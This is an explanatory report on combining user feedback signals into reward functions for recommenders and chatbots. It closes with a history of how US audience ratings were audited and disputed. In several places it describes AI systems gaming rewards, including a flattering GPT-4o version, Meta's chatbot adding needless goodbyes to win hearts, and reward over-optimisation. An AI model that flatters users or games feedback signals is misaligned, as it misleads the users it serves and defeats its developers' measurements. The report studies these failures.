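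Small errors in the network caused large errors in the results. Milli, Belli and Hardt at first left out the links from clicking and opening to "See less often", since users could press it without doing either. In that version a click lowered the probability of value to 32 per cent, and most other actions seemed to lower it too. The researchers found that people often clicked to see what a tweet was before rejecting it, so clicked tweets got more rejections partly because users knew more about them. A cruder version, which treated all the actions as independent once value was known, produced negative probabilities for almost every action.

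The method also needs information that the logs don't contain. To estimate how often people click on tweets they value, Milli, Belli and Hardt compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. If Twitter had trained the algorithm to get clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would wrongly treat those clicks as evidence of value. The researchers call this step a heuristic that needs care.

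A biased anchor is a worse problem, because it distorts the meaning of every other signal. Suppose a chatbot company used thumbs-down as its anchor, and users gave a thumbs-down to 4 per cent of bad answers in general but only 0.4 per cent of flattering answers. The method would count at least 90 per cent of flattering answers as valuable to users, even if all of them were bad. It would then treat whatever tends to follow flattery, such as a long conversation or a grateful reply, as a sign of value.

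The high score for replies may be an example. Epstein and colleagues later found that some users on X tended to reply to posts that clashed with their values. People who enjoy an argument have little reason to press "See less often", so the anchor can't distinguish a good conversation from a quarrel. However, the two studies covered different parts of the platform and different years, and some people may value a quarrel.

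The researchers judged the model mainly by whether its ordering of signals made sense. This check is reasonable and exposed the missing links. But they corrected the network after seeing implausible results, so the final version's plausible ordering is weaker evidence for the model. Comparing the model's estimates with users' survey answers would have been a better test.

### Predicting a later outcome

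Companies often avoid defining value and instead choose weights that predict an outcome they already want, such as retention. They call this outcome the north star metric. Medical researchers have long done something similar with surrogates, which are early measurements that stand in for later ones. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of counts of a type of white blood cell standing in for deaths from AIDS.

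A developer with several early signals can fit a model that predicts the later outcome from them and use its prediction, which economists call a surrogate index, as the composite. The index correctly estimates how a new version of a product affects the outcome only if the version's effect occurs entirely through the measured signals and the signals still predict the outcome as they used to. Meta's chatbot shows how this can fail. Hearts had predicted retention under the old model, but there is no reason to expect that the hearts the new model received for unnecessary goodbyes would predict it too.

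Tripuraneni and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions by comparing experiments instead of users. Enthusiastic users may both leave more hearts and stay longer, even if hearts have no effect on staying. A more useful question is whether the product changes that raised hearts in past A/B tests also raised retention. The researchers define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the later outcome:

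quality = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ÷ spread)

The true correlation is between the changes' real effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the test's measurement error, and spread is the variance of the real effects on the proxy across tests.

Suppose a developer is choosing between thumbs-ups and visits in the second week. In a small test, the noise equals the spread for thumbs-ups and is eight times the spread for visits. A test with 16 times as many users has a sixteenth of the noise.

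| Signal | True correlation | Quality in the small test | Quality in the large test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-ups | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Second-week visits | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Thumbs-ups are the better guide in the small test, and visits are the better guide in the large one. The best weights therefore depend on the size of the test as well as on the signals, so a company that uses the same weights for every test will often use the wrong weights.

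Choosing the weights for a composite has the same form as choosing investments, where agreement with the outcome is the return and variance is the risk. Apart from a rule against negative weights, the solution resembles Milli, Pierson and Garg's formula, because both divide a measure of usefulness by variance. Two signals that move together have to share weight, as two very similar companies would in a sensible portfolio.

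Past tests contain misleading correlations. If chance puts more enthusiastic users into one group, thumbs-ups and retention will both be higher there, even if the product change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model to separate these chance movements from real effects. They applied the method to 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system and report that the combined metrics it produced compared well with several alternatives.

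The method assumes that the next test will resemble the earlier ones. That is plausible for a team that makes hundreds of small changes to a recommendation system, but much less so for a chatbot company that has mostly tested layout changes and now wants to test a model with a different personality.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, look at the same trade-off with 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments. They measure each metric's sensitivity, which is how often it shows a statistically significant change, and how closely it agrees with the north star's long-term value. The more sensitive metrics tended to agree less, and the north star's own short-term value agreed best but was the least sensitive. Their method finds the weightings for which neither sensitivity nor agreement can improve without the other getting worse, but somebody still has to choose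 among them. The resulting proxies were eight times as sensitive as the north star and consistently moved in the same direction. However, "long-term" here means roughly the last week of an experiment, which may be too soon for users' regret to show.

A large test may measure the north star well enough to use it directly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes shifting weight gradually between the proxy and the north star, based on the size of the test and how closely the proxy has tracked the north star in past experiments. A company with an excellent proxy should run more tests and make them smaller.

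None of this shows that the north star is good for users. A perfect predictor of retention would have favoured HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, if its users kept coming back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are better evidence than long sessions because the reflective self decides whether to visit. Even in that model, a visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. In the earlier example, the user would return to either changed feed, although one was worth 20 to them and the other only 5.

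The distinction is easy to lose when a company calls its target satisfaction. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *An Enhanced-State Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Multi-Task Fusion in Large-Scale Recommender Systems*, describe a short-video service at Tencent News whose stated aim is to maximise user satisfaction. They set the weights on likes, shares and other actions by analysing how each correlates with time spent. The new system increased time spent by 0.58 per cent and views longer than ten seconds by 3.84 per cent. Because the weights were chosen to favour viewing, these gains can't show that viewers were more satisfied.

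### Weights that state a trade-off

Cursor's autocomplete tool shows a more direct way to set weights. In the simplified reward described earlier, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. More generally, if an accepted suggestion earns a and a rejected one costs c, showing a suggestion is worthwhile only when the chance of acceptance is above:

c ÷ (a + c)

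With Cursor's numbers, the threshold is 25 per cent, so one useful suggestion offsets three unwanted ones. Programmers can understand that trade-off, disagree with it and even check it. If a useful suggestion saves six seconds and an unwanted one wastes two, the threshold should be 2 ÷ (6 + 2), or 25 per cent. If an unwanted one wastes four seconds, the threshold should be 40 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate the idea, but their actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code. They contrast their approach with that of GitHub Copilot, a rival tool that in 2022 used a separate model to score each situation and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. If that score was a probability of acceptance, as they guess, the threshold implied that one useful suggestion was worth between five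 and six unwanted ones.

Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers worked as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions with fewer interruptions. Together, these figures are better evidence of an improvement than the acceptance rate alone, because a tool could raise that rate by making only the safest suggestions.

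This approach works well for autocomplete because both outcomes affect the programmer's time. It would be harder to say how many factual errors a heart reaction is worth. The designer also has to assign a value to every other outcome, including ones that nobody expected. For example, Cursor's team discarded Composer's broken tool calls from the training data, so the model wasn't penalized for them until Jackson, Trapani and colleagues counted them as failures.

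### Asking people, and checking what happened to them

Surveys can supply the measure of value that the formula and the anchor method have to assume. A platform asks a sample of users whether they valued something and compares how often each action occurred when they said yes and when they said no. The difference is the action's value-faithfulness.

Users of the earlier chatbot give a thumbs-up to 2 per cent of helpful answers and 0.5 per cent of unhelpful ones, and they continue the conversation after 60 per cent of helpful answers and 40 per cent of unhelpful ones. The value-faithfulness is therefore 1.5 percentage points for thumbs-ups and 20 points for continuing. If the typical prediction error is half a point for thumbs-ups and 10 points for continuing, the formula gives thumbs-ups 30 times the weight of continuing. Even with this weight, thumbs-ups supply only about 70 per cent of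 the expected gap in score between a helpful answer and an unhelpful one, because they are so rare.

The weakness of this calculation is that it needs many survey responses. With 1,000 responses, half of them about helpful answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the value-faithfulness of thumbs-ups would run from about 0.1 to 2.9 points, so the correct weight could be almost double the estimate or close to zero. With 10,000 responses, the interval narrows to between 1.1 and 1.9 points. These figures also assume that respondents are typical, which more responses won't guarantee.

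Surveys can be useful even when they are too small to set weights. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction, and relying less on engagement if they don't. Companies can also ask how satisfied people were after sessions of different lengths. In the moreish feed from the earlier example, satisfaction would rise with length up to about 25 items and then fall. Only about 4 per cent of sessions would last longer than that, so a small random survey could easily miss the decline. Another option is to ask people how long they had meant to stay. But minimising unwanted time would be a poor goal on its own, because a product that nobody used would have no unwanted time.

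When users are asked matters as much as how many answer. Flattered users will probably praise the chatbot in a survey as readily as they would give it a thumbs-up. Asking again after a month would give them time to find out whether the advice was good, but by then fewer would reply and some would have forgotten the conversation.

The methods differ a good deal in what they demand from a developer.

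| Method | What the developer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness ÷ variance | A measure of value, such as survey answers, and estimates of prediction error | The measure is biased, the errors are correlated or a signal is easy to game |
| Anchor signal | One trusted signal and a correct account of how actions affect each other | Users rarely press the anchor on some kinds of bad output |
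| Predicting a later outcome | Many past A/B tests that recorded the outcome | The new version is unlike the old ones, or the outcome doesn't benefit users |
| Stating a trade-off | An estimate of what each outcome costs or saves the user | The reward omits an outcome that the model can exploit |

A new company with few past tests can't use the third method, but it can still survey users or state a trade-off. A company with enough data to use several methods should compare the results. If all the methods lead to the same choice between versions of a chatbot, the exact weights don't matter for that decision. If they lead to different choices, the company's signals probably measure different things in that case.

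For some products, developers can also measure benefit without asking users for an opinion. The maker of a homework chatbot could give a few hundred pupils a short test, without the chatbot, a week after they use it, and repeat this for each new version. Over many versions, it could see whether changes that raised thumbs-ups or return visits also raised test scores, and give more weight to the signal that better tracked those scores. This would cost far more than counting thumbs-ups and would measure only the knowledge and skills tested. But it would help distinguish pupils who learned something from those who only enjoyed the conversations.

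## When should signals be kept apart instead of added?

Whatever weights a developer chooses, a weighted sum cannot select some balanced options, and a large enough gain on one signal can offset a serious failure on another.

### A balanced option that no weights select

Suppose the maker of a homework chatbot scores three candidate models out of 10 for how much pupils learn and how much time they save.

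| Model | Learning | Time saved | Equal-weight score | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C scores 5 under any weights that add up to 1. A scores more than 5.5 when learning has over half the weight, and B does when learning has under half. C therefore never has the highest score, although it is the only model that does acceptably on both.

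On a chart with learning on the horizontal axis and time saved on the vertical, A is at the bottom right, B is at the top left and C is between them. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and maximising the total means sliding that line outwards until it reaches the last candidate. This is always A or B, because C lies just inside the line from A to B. Mathematicians call a trade-off curve that dents inwards like this non-convex. If C scored 6 on both, it would lie outside the line from A to B and win whenever learning had between 44 and 56 per cent of the weight.

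The problem disappears if only averages matter. A chatbot that behaves like A in half of its conversations and like B in the other half averages 5.5 on both measures, which beats C. Language models' responses are already sampled at random, so training could produce this mixture. But each pupil would get either tutoring that takes all evening or just the answers, so the sum fails when the developer wants balance within each conversation.

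*FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, shows how a gain on one signal can outweigh a failure on another. The reward combined a learned preference score, which had no upper limit, with automatic checks scored from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, the preference score rose to 28.7 while geometric correctness reached only 0.38. With equal weights, one extra point of preference would offset a drop in geometric correctness from 1 to 0. Rescaling the preference score makes such a failure harder to offset, but still possible.

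### Limits instead of fixed weights

One alternative is a constraint, which sets a limit on one signal and maximises another within it. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harm, c. The training problem is:

maximise average r, subject to average c ≤ d

The developer chooses a limit d on harm. The algorithm then maximises r − λ × (c − d), where r is the reward, c is the measured harm, and λ is a multiplier that rises when harm is above the limit and falls towards zero when harm is below it. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent harmful replies and the algorithm adds ten times the excess to λ after each round. If 5 per cent of the model's replies are harmful, λ rises by 0.3. If harm later drops to 1 per cent, λ falls by 0.1.

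The developer can state the limit in a unit other people understand, without having to guess which weight will achieve it. A fixed weight that kept harm at 2 per cent early in training might allow much more later, once the model had learned new ways to raise r.

An average limit can still allow harm to be concentrated on a few users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot could give those users harmful replies half the time and still meet a 1 per cent limit on harmful replies. An average limit also doesn't select model C. If the developer requires an average of at least 4 for time saved, the best mixture behaves like A two thirds of the time and like B one third. It averages 7 for learning and 4 for time saved, but most pupils still save almost no time.

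Several later methods modify *Safe RLHF*. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training. A changing multiplier can make training oscillate around the limit, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses whether the final model settles down, rather than the average of the models along the way.

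Limits can also stop a developer from pushing a useful signal too far. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, treat each reward model as a good proxy only up to a certain score. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains one way to find that score, called the proxy point. Researchers train models to maximise the reward with no drift penalty, and plot the results against a more trusted "gold" score to see where further gains stop helping. They then solve:

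minimise drift from the starting model, subject to each reward reaching its proxy point

The multipliers act as weights that change during training, so a reward loses its influence once it reaches its target. Moskovitz and colleagues report that this improves performance on their evaluations. Meta could have used such a target to stop raising predicted hearts once its chatbot was reasonably warm, even if farewells would have earned more. The drawback is that the method requires the gold score, and a developer who had a trusted measure of whether answers helped would have much less need for hearts.

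### Lowest scores, flattened gains and separate prompts

A developer who wants model C can score each candidate by its worst signal:

score = min(r₁, r₂, …)

C then wins by 5 to 1. But the rule needs a common scale just as much as a sum does. If the developer multiplies every time score by ten, the lower scores become 10 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C, and A wins. Improving any signal except the weakest also leaves the overall score unchanged. If the signals are noisy, the lowest one will often be low by chance.

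The evidence for worst-case scoring comes from a simpler problem. Coste and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained against several reward models and scored responses cautiously, for example by using the lowest rating. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, this always reduced over-optimisation and beat using a single reward model. But all the models estimated the same thing on the same scale, so the lowest rating had an obvious meaning. The result is a good reason to be cautious when several models predict thumbs-ups, but it provides little evidence about how to compare thumbs-ups with retention.

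*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the sum but flattens gains once a response is good enough. Each reward r becomes:

u = log σ(r − r₀), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here r₀ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. We can read σ(r − r₀) as the probability that the response is "good" on that property. If the properties are independent, adding the logarithms gives the log probability that the response is good on all of them.

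| Response | Helpfulness above reference | Harmlessness above reference | Plain sum | Chance of being good on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | +4 | −1 | 3 | 26% |
| Balanced | +1 | +1 | 2 | 53% |

The plain sum ranks the lopsided response first, while the transformed sum ranks the balanced one first. Raising a reward from 4 to 8 points above the reference adds only 0.02 to the transformed score, but lowering it from 4 to 8 points below the reference subtracts almost 4. This suits signals such as warmth, where more stops being better beyond some point. However, the developer has to choose the reference, and a high one makes ordinary answers look like failures. The transform also discards real differences between good and excellent answers.

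Another option is never to add the rewards for the same response. Meta's heart experiment used a separate set of prompts for each reward, which amounts to maximising:

w₁ × (average r₁ on prompt set 1) + w₂ × (average r₂ on prompt set 2) + …

Han and colleagues found it important to use each reward model only on the kind of prompt it was trained on. Predicted hearts rose with helpfulness but fell with safety, and with separate prompts, the model that predicts hearts doesn't score refusals to dangerous requests. But a reward can't discourage behaviour on prompts where it isn't applied, as the chatbot's needless goodbyes suggest.

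### Standardising each reward before adding

In group-based reinforcement learning, another choice is whether to add rewards before or after standardising them. GRPO, described earlier, adds them first and then standardises the totals across a group of responses to one prompt. Suppose a model writes four responses to a maths problem, and the developer gives one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer.

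| Response | Correct | Short | Add, then standardise | Standardise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The first method gives the correct answer and the short wrong answers identical training signals. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between responses with the same weighted total. That isn't necessarily a fault, since a developer who has chosen the right weights wants equal totals to count equally. GRPO's failure to give extra credit for meeting both goals, mentioned earlier, is harder to defend.

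The second method gives the correct answer more credit because only one response in the group was correct. If two had been correct and only one short, the short one would have received more. Standardising first therefore gives more weight to whichever reward varies less within the group, which may not be the more important one.

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, who proposed this method under the name GDPO, argue that it preserves differences that GRPO erases. But in one of their examples, three responses each meet exactly one of two goals. With equal weights, the two standardised rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO gives all three responses zero, as GRPO does. In their tool-calling experiment, simply leaving out GRPO's division by the spread produced a model with no outputs in the required format, compared with 76 per cent under ordinary GRPO.

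In 2025, Ichihara and colleagues tested standardising signals before adding them, a method they called MO-GRPO. Besides the Llama translation run described earlier, they trained two other models to translate English to Japanese and two to translate English to Chinese. An AI judge compared each trained model's translations with those of its untrained version.

| Model and language | Win rate, add first | Win rate, standardise first |
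|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, Japanese | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Qwen, Japanese | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Llama, Japanese | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen, Chinese | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Llama, Chinese | 33.2% | 71.7% |

Standardising the rewards before combining them won every time. The Qwen result for Japanese is puzzling because accuracy stayed at 0.67 and readability rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so the judge must have been responding to something that neither reward measured. The baseline also added raw rewards with equal weights, so the comparison shows that standardising beats an untuned sum, which is a weaker baseline than a tuned one.

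In 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA, GDPO raised a small Qwen model's average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over five runs. On maths, they compared the methods using three models and five benchmarks. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. With a third reward, for bug-free code, GDPO reduced bugs on all four coding benchmarks, but the share of tests passed was about the same.

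Standardised signals can still have unequal influence on training. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) point out that a reward affects training only in groups where responses differ on it. If responses differ on helpfulness in every group but on some user signal in only one group in a hundred, the user signal supplies a hundredth as much training signal as helpfulness, measured by squared scores. They propose weights proportional to 1 ÷ √(share of groups where the reward varies), which would multiply the rare signal by ten. This would help if the rare signal is reliable, but it would also multiply the noise in an unreliable one.

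Correlated rewards still reinforce each other when they are added. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) removed the correlation before adding. The training reward was higher than GDPO's in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards, by nearly 4 per cent on average. But accuracy on new tasks was no better, and with four rewards it was 0.03 lower. When two rewards have weights of 1 and 0.3, the correction gives the second a negative weight once their correlation exceeds 0.55, so training pushes against that reward. In a maths experiment where two rewards were almost identical, the one for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. Olaleye and colleagues also note that a developer whose weights are meant for the raw rewards has no reason to correct for correlation, and should add the rewards first.

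### Putting one signal first

Standardising treats every reward as a partner. A priority rule instead lets a second reward count only when the first is satisfactory:

reward = r₁ + r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and r₁ otherwise

Liu and colleagues applied this to the length reward, which had dominated training when every answer could earn it. Giving it only to correct answers and using GDPO raised a model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent it had before training. The share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, still far below the 85.6 per cent before training. Changing the length weight also had more predictable effects under this rule.

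The rule doesn't specify how to order answers that are all correct. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) calculate in *CONCUR* that if all eight responses in a group are correct and one scores 0.01 lower on length, standardising magnifies that difference and gives the response −2.47. If four are correct and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets only −1.87, so a trivial difference in length brings a larger penalty than a wrong answer.

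CONCUR changes the secondary scores as little as possible while ensuring that a response with a higher primary score never gets a lower secondary score, and that responses with full marks on the primary get equal secondary scores. Leng and colleagues trained three models on maths, code, instruction following and writing, and compared CONCUR with seven other methods on 15 benchmarks. The table gives average scores for four of the eight methods.

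| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | 54.7 | 57.9 | 55.3 |
| Standardise, then add (GDPO) | 54.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Nash welfare (GEOMA) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 52.9 |
| Strict priority (CONCUR) | 58.7 | 64.0 | 59.1 |

Strict priority clearly performed best on all three models. Halving the weight on the secondary rewards didn't match it, and dropping them improved maths by more than seven points but lowered writing by more than four. GEOMA is based on Nash welfare, which multiplies values together, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. Multiplication would pick C in the homework example, by 25 to 10, but in these tests GEOMA did worse than adding on every model. Adding first also beat GDPO on two of the three models, though some of these gaps are small enough to be noise.

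A priority rule is only as good as its primary signal. Under CONCUR, any difference in the primary reward, however small, outranks the secondary rewards. Leng and colleagues accept that this is wrong when a designer would give up a little of the primary reward for a large gain in the secondary ones. Correct maths answers and passing code tests are unusually reliable signals. If thumbs-ups were the primary signal, the rule would favour responses that agree with users, because users like agreement.

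Multiplication can also work as a partial veto. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), on customer-support agents, uses a reward built around p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where p is the precision of an answer's claims and c measures how fully it answers the request. A complete answer with half its claims unsupported scores 0.50, while an accurate answer that covers 30 per cent of the request scores 0.51. A simple average would favour the first by 0.75 to 0.65. The final agent had the lowest hallucination rate of those tested, 8.6 per cent of text answers, and also answered most often. The paper also adds a "rulebook gate" for recurring errors. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines separately standardised rewards, gates that depend on the prompt, and a veto against reward hacking.

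The more vetoes a developer uses, the more harmless models it will block by mistake. Suppose a developer blocks any release that fails even one of ten tests, and each test wrongly fails a harmless model 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the developer will block about 40 per cent of harmless models.

### Weights for each user and feedback in words

A developer could also leave part of the trade-off to be decided when someone uses the model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* keeps the language model frozen and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as it generates text. In principle, a user could then move a slider between brief and thorough answers without the company training a new model, so people who want different things would no longer have to share one exchange rate. But if the slider sets weights in a sum, it would still never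 select model C, because moving it from learning to time saved would switch directly from model A to model B.

The system can also infer preferences from what each user types. *UPSHIFT* (2026) steers a frozen model using a person's own follow-up messages. It assumes that when people correct a chatbot, they are on average trying to get a response they will like better:

average (value of the next response − value of the previous one) > 0

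This works for a person who keeps asking for shorter answers. It is riskier for someone who keeps asking the chatbot to agree with a delusion, since the method would adapt to that wish too. Personal weights therefore suit style, within limits on accuracy and harm that users can't switch off. Users who never adjust a slider still get the developer's default.

Written feedback retains the reason for a reaction, which every score discards. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates feedback that improves a single answer from feedback that permanently changes the model. Li, Jiang and Li (2026) use feedback to improve a single answer in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*. Their method treats a complaint as evidence of a requirement that the answer violated, and repeatedly tests its interpretation before relying on it. On the RecMovie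 task, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time within 20 attempts, compared with at most 42 per cent for methods that put the same feedback in a prompt. With 60 attempts, the figures were 86 and 48 per cent.

In *More Than a Score*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use written feedback in training. They note that a shopping system gets the same low reward for recommending finance books to a fantasy reader as for recommending fantasy books the reader already owns, although the two mistakes need different corrections. Their system makes a recommendation, a language model playing the customer writes a review of it, and the system tries again. In one case, the simulated customer wanted "less romance and more adventure", and the system changed its recommendation from *Twilight* to *The Lightning Thief*.

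On three Amazon datasets, training with customers' reviews put the item the customer chose next in the top ten recommendations 6 to 13 per cent more often than MiniOneRec, which learns from scores alone. The rates were still low, at 5.3 per cent compared with 4.8 for phone products. Replacing the reviews with "I like it" or "I do not like it" helped little, and using another customer's reviews was worse than using none. The improvement therefore came from the customer's own reasons.

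However, training took 1.47 times as long, and the feedback was simulated. The method still uses a numerical reward, based mainly on whether a recommendation matched the customer's next choice. The written feedback helps the system find better candidates, and the reward determines which ones it learns to repeat. A company using written complaints this way would still have to decide what the reward should measure.

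### The case for a plain sum

A plain sum is easy to inspect and tune. Facebook's formula fitted on a page, so people inside and outside the company could argue about giving an angry reaction five points. To tune a sum, a developer can train a few versions with different weights and compare them. Han and colleagues found that simple mixing worked reasonably well and that trying several weights limited over-optimisation, although they suggested constraining hearts by helpfulness in future.

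Defenders of the sum can also argue that setting a threshold implicitly sets a weight. Once the multiplier λ in *Safe RLHF* has settled, a fixed sum with the same multiplier has the same best policy under the usual drift penalty. If the limit applies to the rate of harmful replies and λ settles at 5, the developer has in effect decided that cutting that rate by one percentage point is worth 0.05 points of helpfulness. Tightening the limit raises λ. A developer who sets a limit and never checks λ doesn't know how much helpfulness they are trading for less harm.

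This holds for limits on averages, and it is a good reason to record the multipliers. It doesn't hold for a per-response rule that gives false answers no credit, because no fixed weight on an unbounded signal can guarantee that. Strict priority among signals also has a drawback, since it makes one of them the "dictator" in Arrow's theorem.

Published comparisons don't establish whether user signals should be kept apart or added. Standardising rewards before adding them worked better than adding them first in Ichihara and colleagues' translation tests and most of NVIDIA's tests. It did worse on two of the three models in the CONCUR experiments, where strict priority beat both. All of these tests used rewards such as correctness, readability and length, and none measured real users' reactions. Meta did test on real users, but it compared only versions that added the signals.

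Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends mostly on how much harm a failure would do. Adding thumbs-ups to continued conversations is reasonable when both are noisy evidence that an answer helped, because misjudging one answer does little damage. A false claim about medication can do serious harm, so a developer should give an answer that contains one no credit for thumbs-ups or hearts.

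## How were audience ratings audited and disputed?

How signals are combined matters little if the underlying figures are wrong, and people who depend on those figures may not trust whoever collects them. American broadcasters and advertisers have had this problem with audience ratings for more than 60 years. A one per cent error can shift hundreds of millions of dollars between them, so both have a reason to check the ratings.

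### Missing diaries and invented surveys

In January 1963 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, got the three largest American rating firms to agree to stop overstating their accuracy. Television Digest (1963) credited this to earlier hearings by a Senate committee. A House subcommittee led by Oren Harris went much further in hearings that opened in March, where its investigators compared what the firms had told clients with the firms' own files.

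*Chains of Gold* (Buzzard, 1990) describes what investigators found at two ratings firms. Videodex, a small firm, had closed its national sample of 9,200 homes in 1958 but sold the ABC network a national study in 1959, using figures from old diaries in a warehouse. The American Research Bureau (ARB), the second-largest firm, did much better. When investigators asked about a reported sample of 160 homes, it produced 160 diaries.

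Nielsen was the main target, since it collected 90 per cent of the money spent on national ratings, according to Time. Its national panel had 1,200 homes, and it had replaced only 12 per cent of them since 1947. For one survey, Nielsen claimed a sample of 205 diaries but could produce only 123. In Louisville, the radio diaries it threw out contained 26 per cent of the listening to stations that didn't subscribe to its service, but only 5 per cent of the listening to subscribers. If two stations had equal audiences, this would make the subscriber's look 28 per cent larger. Nielsen replied that its radio reports needed diaries without mistakes. That might explain why it discarded so many diaries, but it doesn't explain why non-subscribers lost five times as large a share of their listening.

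The hearings led the firms to start disclosing how they chose samples and edited diaries, and reminding clients that ratings were estimates. ARB doubled its local samples and raised its prices by 50 to 60 per cent. Harris's staff also wanted firms to publish each rating as a range. ARB's president had admitted that a rating of 22 could be anything from 18 to 26, which is enough to change which programme comes first. But Television Digest reported that the broadcasters' ratings council was basically against publishing ranges.

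In November 1963, the FTC tried to create competition with a second order, which made Nielsen license its meter patents free for four years. The order had little lasting effect on network television, where Nielsen remained dominant until the 1980s.

### An auditor that can't compel anyone

Harris's committee decided against regulation, and in 1964 the industry set up its own auditor, the Broadcast Rating Council, now called the Media Rating Council (MRC). Its members are companies that use ratings, including broadcasters, cable networks, advertisers and their agencies. Rating firms can't join. The council started with 15 members, according to Next TV's *Built With Accuracy in Mind*. Barrett Media's *What Is the Media Rating Council, and Why Does it Exist?* puts its board at about 170. Each membership carries one vote, but a company can hold several memberships.

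A rating firm that wants accreditation must submit to an annual audit by independent accountants. *S. 1372, The Fair Ratings Act* (2011), the published record of a 2005 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, describes the process. Auditors check how the firm recruits its sample, whether the sample matches the population, how accurate the meters or diaries are, and how the firm edits the data and calculates the ratings. Their reports are 150 to 300 pages long. A committee of the accrediting body's members reads the report and the firm's reply, then votes on a recommendation, and the full board decides.

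In the early years the council only checked whether firms did what they said they did, so a firm with a poor method could pass if it described the method accurately. Buzzard quotes a quip that the council measured "honesty, not sanity". Later audits also looked at how well a service performed, and the council sometimes withheld accreditation because of what they found.

But the council can't force a firm to apply, decide when the audit happens, or stop the firm from selling a service that fails. After Nielsen's local Hispanic service twice failed to win accreditation in 2000 and 2001, Nielsen withdrew it from the process and kept selling it. The audit reports are also confidential, so outsiders usually learn only whether a service passed.

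Some of this secrecy protects panel homes from outside influence. Gale Metzger, who worked for Nielsen during the 1963 hearings, told the senators that one of the congressional investigators later used what he had learned to help a well-known entertainer. Some of Nielsen's panel homes received messages encouraging them to watch the entertainer's special. Publishing panel members' addresses would invite more of this, but an auditor's findings could be published without that risk. Metzger, who went on to run a radio ratings service, thought every client should be able to read the audits and said he had been happy to show his own.

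### Did people meters miss minority viewers?

Nielsen had used people meters for its national ratings since 1987, but local ratings still depended on diaries. In 2001 it began replacing the diaries with people meters in Boston. The MRC audited the Boston service and refused to accredit it. Nielsen sold it anyway, but most local broadcasters refused to pay for it. That gave Nielsen a strong reason to make the changes the MRC wanted, and it won accreditation about nine months after the first audit.

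People meters were more contentious in New York. In a February 2004 test there, some programmes popular with black viewers had much lower ratings than in the diaries. The coalition Don't Count Us Out, quoted by HispanicAd, said that people meters undercounted top programmes among black and Latino viewers by up to 25 per cent, and that the audiences of several programmes had dropped by more than 60 per cent. News Corp., which owned stations that stood to lose from the change, sponsored the coalition. RetailWire's *The Storm Over Nielsen’s People Meters* puts the cost of the coalition's media campaign at between $2 million and $5 million.

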